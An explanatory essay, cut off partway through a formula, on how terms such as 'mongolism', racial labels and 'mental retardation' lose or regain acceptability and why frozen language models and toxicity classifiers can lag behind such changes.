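# How language models handle terms whose acceptability changes after training

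## What changes when a word stops being acceptable, and what stays fixed in a trained model?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing from particular years. Communities keep revising the words they accept for people, illnesses and places. After training, a model stays the same unless somebody intervenes, so its vocabulary can fall behind its users'.

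Medicine offers a well-documented example of such a revision, which few people would now want to reverse. In 1866 the English physician John Langdon Down borrowed a racial classification then in fashion and called a group of patients at the asylum he ran Mongolian. By the turn of the century "mongolism" was a widely used medical term (Ward, *John Langdon Down*, 1999). In 1959 the geneticist Jérôme Lejeune traced the condition to an extra copy of chromosome 21. Two years later a group of scientists wrote to the *Lancet*, the British medical journal, and asked their colleagues to drop the word. They argued that it misled people about the cause, since the condition had nothing to do with genes from Asia, and that it forced "an embarrassing term" on the growing number of Chinese and Japanese researchers in the field. The journal's editor chose "Down's syndrome" from the several replacements they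 offered, and the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed the choice in 1965 after Mongolia had objected to the old name.

Usage changed slowly. *What's in a Name?* (Leshin, 2003) reprints a 1966 discussion in London in which specialists could not agree on a term. One of them, Cummins, thought the racial objection was imaginary, because medicine has many words with mistaken origins that trouble no one. The geneticist Lionel Penrose had signed the 1961 letter but was still using the old word five years later because, he said, it was short and everybody understood it. Another participant, Forssman, used "Down's syndrome" and found that physicians kept asking him about this "new" syndrome. The old terms lasted into the 1970s. As late as November 2017, according to Cambridge University Press' *How did Down syndrome get its name?*, a nutritionist apologised and recalled 20,000 copies of a book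 that used "mongolism" for the condition.

The usage norm changed in those years. A usage norm is a community's shared expectation about which word is acceptable for a thing, from whom and in what setting. North American writers mostly dropped the possessive after a 1974 conference and now write "Down syndrome", while British writers largely kept "Down's", so two norms coexist for the same condition. With slurs, the speaker can matter more than the word. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed words in Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, asked members of each community to judge examples from online posts, and argues against assuming that members of the same community agree.

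### Three kinds of change

The simplest change is a new word for the same thing, as when "Down's syndrome" replaced "mongolism". Anyone with a list of old and new terms can make this kind of substitution.

Sometimes a word stays in use but its connotations change. Down's papers are full of "idiots" and "imbeciles", which Ward describes as ordinary descriptive terms of the time, and Down ran an institution called the Royal Earlswood Asylum for Idiots. Linguists call a change for the worse pejoration and a change for the better amelioration. A slur can lose some of its stigma through reclamation, in which the group it targets uses it to express pride or fellowship. Pejoration also tends to cause replacement, and the polite new word may take on the stigma of what it names and need replacing too, a cycle known as the "euphemism treadmill".

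A word can also gain an offensive sense while keeping its innocent one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a lexicon of 19 such English words, among them "snowflake", "ratchet" and "karen". They started from 21,263 entries in existing lists of offensive vocabulary and kept words that had at least one neutral and one derogatory sense and appeared both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then narrowed the list with language models and by hand. The 19 words have 117 senses, 73 of them neutral, so a filter that checks only spelling cannot separate neutral uses from insults. All 19 became more offensive over time, which the researchers attribute to their sources: sober newspapers for the early period and mostly extremist forums for the recent one. The lexicon is therefore not evidence that offensive words seldom become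 acceptable again.

Doctors replaced "Mongol" as a medical term and people took it up as an insult, but it has remained the name of a people throughout. Uuganaa Ramsay, who founded the Scottish charity Mongol Identity, campaigns against the insult and for wider knowledge of the ethnicity and culture the word properly names. A filter that blocked every use of the word would also remove her arguments against the insult.

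### How training fixes a model's habits

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a huge collection of text well. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that the resulting model always represents some variety of language, whether or not anybody chose it. They define a variety as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them, in what setting and over what period. On this view, a model has a period as well as a dialect, and they conclude that developers must keep updating it with contemporary text. Their argument is theoretical, not experimental, but it explains why a model can reflect a norm that nobody chose to put there.

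A model's training cut-off is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cut-off of 30 April 2026 for that model. For its Claude models, Anthropic publishes both the date the training data end and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", often earlier, up to which the model's knowledge is fullest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as both dates for that model, which was released that September. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the data at July 2025. Such gaps probably arise because people keep writing about any given month for years, so the training data include relatively little about the last months before a cut-off. A word that became unacceptable in the spring of 2025 could well appear in Haiku 4.5's data mostly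 in its earlier, acceptable use.

Training data can be mostly old even when its cut-off is recent. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on news up to the end of 2019, but only 6.3% of its training documents came from the final two years. If a norm changed during those two years, the old usage would still have been much more common in the data.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text, and the developer then turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Anthropic (2026) says it aims for its current models to behave in line with the values in a written constitution. In one common method, people or other models compare answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they preferred, usually with a reward model, which is trained on such comparisons to score answers. These comparisons also date from a particular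 time, so a rater's preference for the term considered polite in 2023 keeps influencing the model's wording for as long as the model is in use.

Many services add a toxicity classifier, a separate model that labels or scores text as hateful, offensive or harmful. A company can run one on what users type, on what the assistant writes, or on posts on a social network that has no assistant. Because the classifier has its own training data, it also has its own training cut-off, which may be years earlier or later than the assistant's.

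### What an operator can still change

Most commercial models are frozen, meaning that their weights don't change after release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model name in its current scheme refers to one fixed set of weights, and that an updated version gets a new name. It also states that parts around the model can change, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word from the model's predictions, and that these updates occasionally alter behaviour slightly. So if a frozen model's wording changes between March and October, the cause may be a new filter.

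The operator, meaning whoever runs the service, can introduce a newer norm in several ways without changing the model's weights. The most direct is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's own apps use it to supply up-to-date information and that the company revises it periodically. Those revisions do not reach developers who call the model directly from their own software. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about events after the model's cut-off, with the explanation that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". An operator could write a similar notice about a word. The operator can also use search or another form of retrieval, which fetches documents at the time of use and places them in the model's input, or add a written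 policy, a set of rules in ordinary language that the model has to apply.

Two experiments give some reason to expect text in the input to have an effect, though neither tested terminology. Lazaridou and colleagues looked at words that had become common only after their model's cut-off, and measured perplexity, a score that rises as predictions get worse. Perplexity was about 695 at a new word's first appearance in a document and about 76 at its second, provided that the first was still within the text the model could draw on. That result concerns repeating a word, which requires much less than using it properly. Anthropic reports a comparison of behaviour on requests about politics. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time in the company's own app, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed.

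Retraining is needed to change what instructions can't, especially how the model behaves when it has no instructions. A conventional toxicity classifier has no system prompt and simply returns a score for each text. To change how it scores a word, the operator must retrain it on newly labelled examples or add a word list. An operator who uses a general language model as the moderator can edit the policy instead, and the result then depends on how closely the model follows it.

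### Writing, understanding and penalising

A model can be out of date in the words it writes, the words it understands, or the words it penalises in other people's writing, for example by flagging a post or marking down an answer. It can be out of date in one of these ways but not the others.

If a clinic in 1970 were still using a model frozen after training on medical journals up to the end of 1961, the model would write the outdated term "mongolism" in a referral, because decades of papers did. It would understand "Down's syndrome" in an incoming letter, since its training text included the *Lancet* letter that proposed the name. If asked to screen the clinic's mail for abuse, it would flag neither term, which few people would have faulted while the old word was still in print. Penrose was in much the same position in 1966. Forssman's colleagues had the opposite problem, because they did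 not recognize a new name.

The fix depends on this distinction. One line in a system prompt would fix the clinic's letters. For a word absent from its training data, the model needs a definition or a search that finds one. Mistakes in penalising words are harder to notice because they affect someone outside the conversation. A person whose post is removed over a reclaimed word usually cannot see the classifier's score or correct it.

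### What counts as drift

Temporal drift is a growing mismatch between a fixed model and the language or norms of a later date. To demonstrate it, a study has to show that the norm changed after the model's training cut-off. The imaginary model of 1961 qualifies, because the *Lancet* had settled on the new name by 1964 and the WHO followed in 1965. A model with a 2026 cut-off that wrote "mongolism" would not qualify, because the norm had changed some sixty years earlier and the newer usage was in its training data. The cause might be the large amount of old text in that data, or careless preference training, and adding a few more months of news to the data would fix neither problem.

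Poor performance on older text is a separate fault, which often comes from applying current norms to the past. Franzese and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been so. To guard against this, they hid both the word and any mention of dates when they had a model sort dictionary definitions. A model that reads the name of the Earlswood asylum as abuse has current norms but misreads 1860s usage. Franzese and colleagues also found that such judgements are noisy. They had two Gemini models pick out offensive words, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in that of a modern one, and took the differences as candidate shifts. Over ten runs, lists from two runs of the same model overlapped by about 20% on average, and lists from different models by about 5%. A single changed answer is therefore very weak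 evidence of drift.

Lazaridou and colleagues used the cleanest design. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a second on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019, then tested both on articles from those two years. The older model's perplexity was higher than the second model's by 6% on one news collection, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection, and the gap was wider for later articles. The second model was a necessary control because some months are harder to predict than others. Both models were small by present standards, and the study measured how well they predicted text without testing whether a term was acceptable. The finding most relevant to changing norms is that the older model predicted "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter" poorly.

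*Hatevolution* (2025) reports that fixed hate-speech benchmarks also become unreliable as hateful language evolves. A good score on a benchmark from the same year as the model is no evidence that the model has kept up with later changes in language. The paper also cites earlier work on Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service whose scores shifted because its operator had updated the model, whereas a frozen model becomes outdated because it stays the same while language changes.

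For terminology, the date that is hard to pin down is usually when the norm changed. For "mongolism", one could defend 1961, 1964, 1965 or some year in the 1970s. A model with a 1963 cut-off would already have been out of date when its training ended if the norm changed in 1961, but would have drifted out of date afterwards if it changed in any of the later years.

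## Why do acceptable words become unacceptable, and sometimes recover?

The scientists who wrote to the *Lancet* about "mongolism" had definite objections to the word, but many words go out of favour without anybody arguing against them. A term that everyone thought polite starts to sound rude, and people look for another.

Linguists have known for more than a century that euphemisms, the milder words people use in place of ones that might offend, often become offensive themselves. In 1905 the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen called this "the usual destiny of euphemisms". Sharon Henderson Taylor called it a "euphemism cycle" in a 1974 article on terms for low intelligence, according to Wiktionary's entry for *euphemism treadmill*. That current name comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *The Game of the Name* (1994) responded to a *Los Angeles Times* style guide that banned or restricted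 some 150 words and phrases.

### The euphemism treadmill

When people look down on something or find it embarrassing, they adopt a word that brings it to mind less directly. With continued use, hearers come to associate the new word with the thing, and the next generation learns it as the ordinary name, unaware that it was ever the polite alternative. The word then sounds as blunt as the one it replaced, and speakers need another.

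The usual example is the series of words for the toilet. "Toilet" once referred to any care of the body, as it still does in "toilet kit". It replaced "water closet", and then "bathroom" and "restroom" replaced it. This history is rather loose. Pinker's version of the chain ends with "lavatory", while Stollznow (2020), in *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill*, starts with "latrine", and neither gives dates. "Bathroom" is still polite, although two later words have supposedly replaced it.

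Pinker's better argument concerns near-synonyms. "Colored people" and "people of color" mean almost the same thing, but only the first is offensive. Literal meaning can't explain the difference, so it must come from what people associate with each phrase.

Taylor noticed that a discarded euphemism can become an insult, because it often sounds more cutting than new slang. Several clinical terms for intellectual disability became insults this way.

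### Taboo and the loss of words

The linguist Kate Burridge sees the treadmill as one case of a more general effect of taboo. In *Euphemism and Language Change*, she adapts Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good, and proposes that bad connotations drive out good ones. A taboo sense is so noticeable that it often displaces a word's other senses. Even words that merely sound like a taboo word can disappear, as "coney" (rabbit) and "feck" (efficiency) did in English. Burridge also cites rating experiments from 1957, in which the unfavourable part of an expression tended to dominate people's judgement of the whole. Those experiments support the idea that bad associations are stronger than good ones, though they did not follow any word over time.

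Burridge describes a case from the Western Desert of Australia, where many communities avoid words that resemble the name of someone who has recently died. After the death of a man named Ngayunya, speakers of some dialects stopped using *ngayu*, their word for "I", and said *nganku* instead. When *nganku* later became taboo too, some speakers adopted the English "me", and others borrowed *ngayu* back from dialects that had kept it. Burridge reports that such bans have been temporary in every case where linguists know the history. A word can therefore become unusable purely by association, and return to use when the association fades.

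Words also fall out of use without becoming offensive. "Golden ager", for an old person, came to sound dated. So the disappearance of a euphemism is not enough to show that it had taken on negative associations.

### A simulated treadmill

Schaden's *Changes In Expressive Meaning* proposes a social mechanism to explain why speakers keep making the effort to adopt new words when the old one would still be understood, which contamination by association does not explain. Schaden tests the proposal in a computer simulation that gives each thing people talk about a distribution of attitudes, from −1 (extreme dislike) to +1 (extreme liking). Opinions may cluster around one value or split into groups that hate it, love it or don't care.

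The simulated speakers are under pressure to seem well disposed. Each one signals the most favourable attitude that listeners will believe, which cannot be far above the speaker's real attitude. Listeners learn to discount these signals. To take invented numbers, a speaker whose real attitude is 0.1 might credibly use a word that suggests 0.3. Once most such speakers use that word, listeners take it to mean about 0.1. Neutral words begin to sound hostile, since a speaker who meant well would have chosen something warmer, and openly negative words may fall out of use. Eventually the people with the most favourable attitudes may introduce a new expression, and the cycle starts again.

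Schaden assumes the social pressure, so his simulation can't show where it comes from. His conference abstract also doesn't compare the simulation with the history of a real word. The model shows only that a treadmill could arise in this way.

In Schaden's simulation, words keep being replaced even when attitudes move towards what people profess, because speakers still want to appear more favourable than they are. Pinker, by contrast, expects names for minorities to "stay put" once equality and mutual respect exist. Julia Serano, who independently came up with much the same idea under the name "activist language merry-go-round", predicts that words for trans people will stop changing when the stigma ends (Serano 2014). But Pinker also remarks that using the latest term often shows mainly that someone reads the right magazines, which fits Schaden's account at least as well as it fits contamination.

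### Names that stay put

The treadmill is not a law, since some stigmatised things keep their names for a long time. "Down syndrome" has lasted since the 1960s, losing only a possessive, though few people would argue that the stigma has gone. "Deaf" is far older, and Pinker points out that many deaf people insist on it and reject "individuals who cannot hear". Some euphemisms have lasted too. Burridge dates "pass away" to the fourteenth century and "elderly", which is still not disrespectful, to the early seventeenth. "Geriatric", by contrast, was neutral in the 1920s but had become contemptuous in everyday speech by the 1960s.

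The communication researchers McGlone, Beck and Pfiester argued in 2006 that familiarity protects a euphemism, because people stop noticing it. Burridge reports that participants in their survey rated well-known expressions such as "pass away" as more polite than unusual ones such as "jump the last hurdle". She objects that an expression has to survive before it can become familiar, and suggests that the vaguest ones last longest. She also admits that the long life of some euphemisms remains a mystery.

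Her objection is fair, but her own side has a similar selection problem. Words that became offensive make better stories than words that stayed acceptable, so articles about euphemism are more likely to include them. A proper test would take every polite term for a stigmatised thing in a dictionary from, say, 1950, and count how many are offensive now.

A word that has been replaced can also return to favour. Schaden repeats an example from Pinker in which "crippled" gives way to "handicapped", then to "disabled" and finally to "challenged". But by 2020 Stollznow described "disabled" as the preferred term. The American Psychological Association's style guide tells writers to avoid "physically challenged" as condescending, and disability activists have campaigned for "disabled" under the hashtag #SayTheWord.

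Another well-known claim about euphemisms did badly when researchers finally counted. Jespersen, and later the American linguist Robin Lakoff, held that women use euphemisms more than men do, which would make women plausible leaders of the treadmill. Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, assembled 106 pairs of expressions, such as "passed away" and "died". They looked for them in Reddit posts, *New York Times* articles and the debates of the Canadian Parliament and the US Congress, over periods that together run from 1951 to 2020. For each pair they calculated

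euphemism share = uses of the euphemism ÷ (uses of the euphemism + uses of the blunter term),

so that people who simply talk about death more often do not count as more euphemistic. Most pairs showed no clear difference between women and men. With "lady" and "woman", a pair that Lakoff had discussed in detail, men chose the euphemism at a higher rate in three of the four collections for almost the whole period.

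Only 32 to 80 of the study's pairs were common enough to analyse in any one collection, and none of the material was private conversation, which is probably what Jespersen and Lakoff had in mind. The study also did not test who invents new euphemisms. But Jespersen and Lakoff had made the claim decades apart on mainly anecdotal evidence, and Pinker and Burridge also argue for the treadmill mostly from examples.

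### Does a new name change attitudes?

Pinker thinks that renaming something does not change how people see it. In his view, "concepts, not words, are in charge", so a new name takes on the attitudes people already have toward the thing. He still thinks people should use the names that others choose for themselves, out of respect. But he objects that constant replacement makes innocent people look like bigots because they are older or live far from universities and newsrooms.

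The linguist John McWhorter accepts much of this but is more cheerful about it. In a passage quoted in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, he calls the process healthy because thought changes more slowly than words, and the old associations eventually attach to each new word. On this view, words need regular replacement because each new one keeps the bad associations away only for a while.

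Burridge defends renaming on different grounds. She argues that many campaigners for new names want people to notice the change, not to hide anything. Those who campaigned for "African American" wanted to emphasise historical roots over colour, and to bring the name into line with "Italian American" and "Japanese American". On this view, a campaign could succeed even if the word later fell out of favour, because what matters is whether the campaign makes people think and who gets to choose the name. She concedes that many people probably never notice the message and just learn the approved word.

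In *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism*, Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016) asked 530 American adults to imagine situations such as choosing a university roommate, and to rank four candidates. One candidate was described as having special needs, having a disability or having a particular disability such as blindness, or had no label. Participants viewed people with "special needs" more negatively than people with "a disability" or a named one. Even participants with a personal connection to disability, such as parents of disabled children, didn't view people more positively when the euphemism replaced the plain term, though many such parents say they prefer the euphemism because it sounds less harsh.

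The result is good evidence against using "special needs" to make a favourable impression, but weaker evidence about the treadmill. When participants wrote down what the two terms brought to mind, "special needs" suggested mainly developmental disabilities and raised more unanswered questions, while "disability" covered a wider range. The terms may therefore have led some participants to imagine different roommates, which would affect their rankings whatever the tone of the phrase. Because the experiment took place at one time, it also can't show whether "special needs" picked up negative associations or was never an effective euphemism.

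### How words recover

Borkowska and Kleparski (2007), in *It Befalls Words to Fall Down*, trace many of the classic cases of words taking on worse or better meanings. "Knave" once meant a boy, then a servant and finally a rogue, a typical case of pejoration. "Knight" also began as a word for a boy but became a title, and "minister" went from meaning a servant to meaning the head of a government department. In their account, words for women have mostly got worse, while words for men have improved more often than not.

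"Knight" improved because knights gained status, as Pinker's view would predict. Other words improved by changing meaning. "Nice" and "fond" both originally meant foolish, as Grammarphobia's *On the euphemism treadmill* notes, but their improvement didn't change how people see fools. A study described in *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024) measured a similar improvement in "to death" as people began to use it figuratively. This kind of improvement is unlikely to help a group that wants its name to be better received, because the word recovers by ceasing to refer to the group.

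A word can also come back because its replacement becomes unacceptable too. Pinker describes "slum" giving way to "ghetto", then to "inner city", and then, in the *Los Angeles Times* guidelines, to "slum" again.

Reclamation is more deliberate. The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two forms, one based on pride and one that stays inside the group. In the pride form, members of the group apply the slur to themselves openly and without shame, and if they succeed, outsiders can eventually use it politely too. "Queer" has largely been reclaimed in this way. Burridge notes that many people now prefer it because it includes bisexual and trans people, whom "gay" and "lesbian" leave out. In the in-group form, members use the word with each other as a sign of fellowship, but it remains an insult from anyone else. Neither "acceptable" nor "offensive" is then correct for every use of the word,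 and group members themselves disagree about particular uses.

Reclamation is hard to reconcile with the view that a word's tone depends only on attitudes to what it names. People who reclaim a slur try to change its tone while the group it names is still stigmatized. Pinker could reply that "queer" became respectable as attitudes to gay people improved, and the history of one word is not enough to establish whether the word's tone or the attitudes changed first.

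### Ordinary words as code

Speakers sometimes want a word to turn hostile without outsiders noticing. An everyday word works well for this because they can tell anyone who objects that they meant it innocently. That excuse is believable only while the innocent sense stays in use, whereas the euphemism treadmill depends on the bad sense replacing the good one.

*HALTT*, Franzese and colleagues' lexicon of 19 such words, shows how they arise. Some are names of things that people began to apply to other people, such as "snowflake", "pansy" and "swine". Others are personal names or occupations that became stereotypes, such as "karen" and "wench", and a few are descriptive terms that narrowed into insults.

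Franzese and colleagues started with 21,263 candidates. Basic cleaning reduced these to 6,696, checks on senses and frequency to 2,503, a language model's judgements of the definitions to 522, and a comparison of historical and modern judgements to 23. The researchers then removed four by hand, including "troll" and "stan". All five words they had chosen in advance as a check survived, but the survival of "snowflake" is weak evidence that the selection worked, because they had told the model playing the historical linguist that this word was not offensive. The lexicon also cannot be used to estimate how common such words are among insults in general, because the researchers looked only for words that keep an innocent sense.

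Word lists check only spelling, so they work badly for words like "snowflake", which can refer to weather or be an insult. The word appears 10,836 times in the old newspapers and 1,923 times in the modern posts, but these raw counts do not separate the two uses. A moderator who blocks the word removes posts about snow along with the insults, and one who doesn't block it leaves the insults up. Even lists of openly rude words are imprecise. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Davidson and colleagues in which keyword matching wrongly flagged as hate speech up to 76% of posts that were offensive but not hateful.

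Blocking a coded insult may also speed up the turnover, because it gives the people who use it a reason to pick a new ordinary word that no existing list will contain. Burridge describes the same pattern in drug slang, where users need a new code word once outsiders learn what the old one means. A White House glossary of drug slang listed more than 2,300 street terms.

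## How fast do norms about terms change?

If a word's acceptability changes within six months, a model that stays in service for two years can be out of date for most of that time, but a change that takes sixty years will hardly affect it. Recorded changes span that whole range and more. Their speed depends largely on whether anybody has the authority to order the change, and the measured speed also depends on whose usage was counted.

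### The S-shaped curve

When one word replaces another, the new word usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last speakers give up the old one. Linguists often describe this with an S-shaped curve:

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s is the new word's share of all uses of the two words, t is the date in years, t0 is the midpoint, when the two are equally common, and k sets how steep the curve is. The formula follows from assuming that the yearly gain in s is proportional to s(1 − s), the share of usage that has switched multiplied by the share that has not. People pick up the new word from those who already use it, so growth is slow when few people use it and slow again when few are left to switch.

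The curve reaches 10% when k(t − t0) equals −ln 9 and 90% when it equals ln 9. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, usage takes about 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90%, or 8.8 years when k = 0.5. At that rate, usage rises from 50% to 62% in the year after the midpoint, but by only about five points in the year after it first reaches 10%. Two models of the same age can therefore be out of date to quite different degrees, depending on where on the curve their training data ended.

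### Racial labels in the United States

American names for Black people have been replaced several times, and the dates of these changes are the best documented of any such series. *Changing Racial Labels from "Colored" to "Negro" to "Black" to "African American"* (1992), by the survey researcher Tom W. Smith, traces them through opinion polls, newspapers, the names of organisations and the wording of survey questions.

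"Colored" was the dominant term in the mid to late nineteenth century. "Negro" began to gain on it late in the century, with support from Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois, and had become the preferred term by the 1930s. No national Black association founded after 1940 and still active in 1990 had "Colored" in its title, though the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People kept its old name. Pollsters kept using the word longer. Pew Research Center's *Racial Labeling in Survey Questions* (2010) quotes a Gallup question from May 1948 about whether "white and colored men" should serve together in the armed forces. The replacement took roughly half a century, but nobody has good enough counts to date its midpoint.

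The next change, from "Negro" to "Black", was much faster. Radical groups such as the Black Panthers favoured "Black", and in speeches and a 1967 book the activist Stokely Carmichael urged people to abandon "Negro". In May 1969, when Gallup asked Black Americans which term they liked most, 38% chose "Negroes", 20% "colored people" and only 19% "Blacks", while 26% named "Blacks" as the term they liked least. By 1974, according to Smith, a clear majority preferred "Black". Some of that jump may come from a change in the question, because the 1974 Roper poll asked what most Black people whom respondents met from day to day preferred to be called, rather than which term respondents themselves liked most.

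Survey questions themselves give a more consistent measure. Smith searched an archive of national surveys and calculated how often their questions used each term. He left out questions about the slogan "black power" and counted some that offered two terms as uses of "Black". The share using "Black" rose from 2.6% in 1965–69 to 84.1% in 1970–74. An S-curve through those two figures, each placed in the middle of its five-year period, has k ≈ 1.06 and a midpoint near the end of 1970, and rises from 10% to 90% in about four years. Such a curve can fit any two points exactly, so the fit is not evidence of the change's shape, and the change could have been faster than the five-year averages suggest. Smith writes that people were hotly debating the switch in 1967 and 1968 and had largely completed it by the early 1970s.

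Hardly anyone seems to have expected this. Surveys in the early 1960s found that both Black and White students rated the colour black much more negatively than white, and the researcher Williams predicted that attempts to reverse this symbolism would fail because it was so deeply entrenched. By 1969, Black college students rated the word "black", with no racial meaning attached, significantly more positively than students had in 1963, while White students' ratings had not changed.

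The old word became unacceptable much more slowly than the new one became standard. In a national survey of Black Americans in 1979–80, about a decade after pollsters had switched to the new word, 64% of those born after 1942 found "Negro" and "colored" unacceptable, but only 32.5% of those born before 1933 did. A model that wrote "Negro" in 1980 would have been using a word that almost no survey still used and that most younger Black Americans found unacceptable, though only a minority of the oldest did.

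The shift to "African American" began with a public campaign. In December 1988 a meeting of Black leaders in Chicago endorsed the term, which had existed since at least the late 1700s, and Jesse Jackson announced the decision. Within roughly six months, the *Washington Post* and the *Los Angeles Times* were using it about four or five times as often as before. Smith judged in 1992 that the term was nearly equal with "Black" and had gained ground faster than any of its predecessors.

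After that, "African American" gained little. In polls collected in Gallup's *Black or African American?*, 18% of Black respondents preferred "African American" in 1991 and 24% in 2007. "Black" fell from 19% to 13%, and 61% said in both years that it didn't matter to them. In 2019, 64% said it didn't matter, and the rest split almost evenly between the two terms. The terms have coexisted for more than thirty years, though someone who fitted an S-curve to newspaper counts in 1990 would probably have predicted that "Black" would disappear. A model whose training ended at any point in those years could have used either term.

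### Terms for intellectual disability

The American Association on Mental Deficiency renamed itself the American Association on Mental Retardation in 1987, according to *A Brief Note Concerning Terminology* from Toledo's Attic. The term "mental retardation" remained in federal law for another 23 years.

Congress replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in a list of health, education and labour statutes through *Rosa's Law* (2010), without changing who was eligible under them. The bill passed the Senate in August and the House in September, and took effect when President Obama signed it on 5 October. Agencies had not yet rewritten their regulations, so under the Act the old term in those regulations was to be read as the new one. The Act did not require states to change their own laws.

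Agencies took months to years to follow. The National Health Interview Survey, a large federal survey, was using the new wording by January 2011 (Stavrakantonaki, 2019, *Effect of a Public Policy Change on Respondent Reporting of Intellectual Disabilities*). The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American psychiatric handbook, changed in 2013. On 1 August of that year, the Social Security Administration's *Change in Terminology* (2013) replaced the term in the rules for judging disability claims. The professional association, by then renamed AAIDD, applauded the change (AAIDD, 2013). The Department of Education published its rule on 11 July 2017, nearly seven years after the Act (Thompson Grants, *Rosa's Law*).

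The natural midpoint for the official change is 2013, but that date is based on decisions, not on how often doctors, teachers or parents used either term. Kaufmann (2018), in *Intellectual disability's introduction in the DSM-5*, described the new name as widely accepted and noted that there was little data on its effects.

The old term had meanwhile given rise to an insult, which most advocates now call the r-word. The insult's acceptability did not change on the same timetable as official usage. NOTUS's *Why the R-Word Is the Defining Slur of the Trump Era*, a 2026 essay by the neurodiversity advocate Sadie Dingfelder, dates the first major organised campaign against it to 2009. Dingfelder credits the campaigns with changing the word's social status, but argues that they did not remove the contempt behind it.

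The slur "retard" came back on the social network X in 2025. X's owner, Elon Musk, used it in a reply on 6 January. In *Use of the slur "retard" triples on X* (2025), Benton and Peterka-Benton found that posts containing the word rose by 207.5% over the next two days compared with the period before, and counted 312,642 such posts in the days around Musk's reply. On 27 November, President Trump used the word about the governor of Minnesota. Benton and Peterka-Benton's *"R-word" slurs triple on X after Donald Trump's Thanksgiving post* (2025) reports a rise of 225.7% by the next day, and 1,129,438 posts between 27 November and 4 December.

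The surges are large, but they are weaker evidence of a changed norm than the percentages suggest. The counts include posts that criticised Musk or Trump for using the word. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that repeating a slur helps to normalise it even when the writer objects. Their data can't test that claim, though they did find that the most shared and most liked posts used the word approvingly. A spike after a famous person's post is also partly people talking about the news. The researchers also found that use never returned to its earlier level after January, and that the total in the November period was about 3.6 times the January total, which is better evidence of a lasting change. Benton told NOTUS in 2026 that the use of slurs in general was up, but that no other slur came close to this one.

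These figures are not evidence that clinicians or federal agencies want the old diagnosis back. The medical term became less acceptable through years of rule-making, while the insult became more acceptable within days, and only on a platform where earlier limits on such language had already weakened.

### Renaming by decree

A body that controls a name can change its own usage in a day. On 28 November 2022, after reports of racist and stigmatising language during that year's outbreak, the WHO recommended "mpox" as the new name for the disease monkeypox. It planned to use both names for a year, until November 2023, while it phased out the old one. These dates come from the WHO's plan and don't measure how quickly doctors or newspapers adopted the new name. The virus kept its name because a separate committee names viruses. "Monkeypox virus" is therefore still correct in a laboratory report,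 and a filter that treated every "monkeypox" after 2022 as an error would be wrong.

An S-curve poorly describes a change like this inside the organisation that orders it. The National Health Interview Survey switched terms by changing its questionnaire, rather than gradually as interviewers copied their colleagues. An organisation with a style guide can change the term on its website and in its press releases within weeks, and a government can rename a place as abruptly, whether or not its neighbours accept the name.

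People outside the organisation are free to ignore its decision. The *Lancet* and the WHO had both backed "Down's syndrome" by 1965, but the older terms lasted into the 1970s. Official and ordinary usage therefore tend to differ for a time after such a decision, and how long this lasts has to be measured separately.

| Change | Start | Midpoint | Near completion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
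| "Colored" to "Negro" | Late 19th century | Not measured | 1930s to 1940s | Names of organisations and writers' accounts |
| "Negro" to "Black" | About 1966–68 | About 1970–71 (estimate) | Early 1970s | Wording of national survey questions |
| "Black" to "African American" | December 1988 | About 1991 (level among those with a preference) | Not reached by 2019 | Polls of Black Americans |
| "Mental retardation" to "intellectual disability" in federal use | October 2010 | About 2013 | 2017 | Dates of laws and rules |
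| "Monkeypox" to "mpox" at the WHO | November 2022 | Not measured | November 2023 (planned) | The WHO's own timetable |
| Return of the r-word on X | January 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Counts of posts |

### Two centuries of spelling and word choice

A few famous cases can't show how much authority speeds up norm change. In *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) tried to measure this effect by studying 2,541 changes in English and Spanish across about five million digitised books from 1800 to 2008.

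The study grouped the changes by who was behind them. For 23 Spanish spellings, such as *quando* becoming *cuando* ("when"), the Royal Spanish Academy ordered the change in one of four reforms between 1815 and 1954. For 900 American spellings, such as "center" for "centre", the pressure came from dictionaries, which can only recommend a spelling. The remaining changes had no effective authority behind them. Most of these involved a Spanish verb form that can take either of two endings, *-ra* or *-se*, and 46 were American expressions that replaced British ones in the United States, such as "garbage" for "rubbish".

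Their model imagines authors adding words to the stock of books each year. A small share of authors, c, are committed to one form whatever anybody recommends. Among the rest, a fraction γ (gamma) follow the institution, and the others copy existing books, choosing each form in proportion to how common it already is. If the institution backs the new form and the committed authors keep to the old one, the new form's share n in the following year is

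n(t+1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ)n(t) + (1 − c)γ

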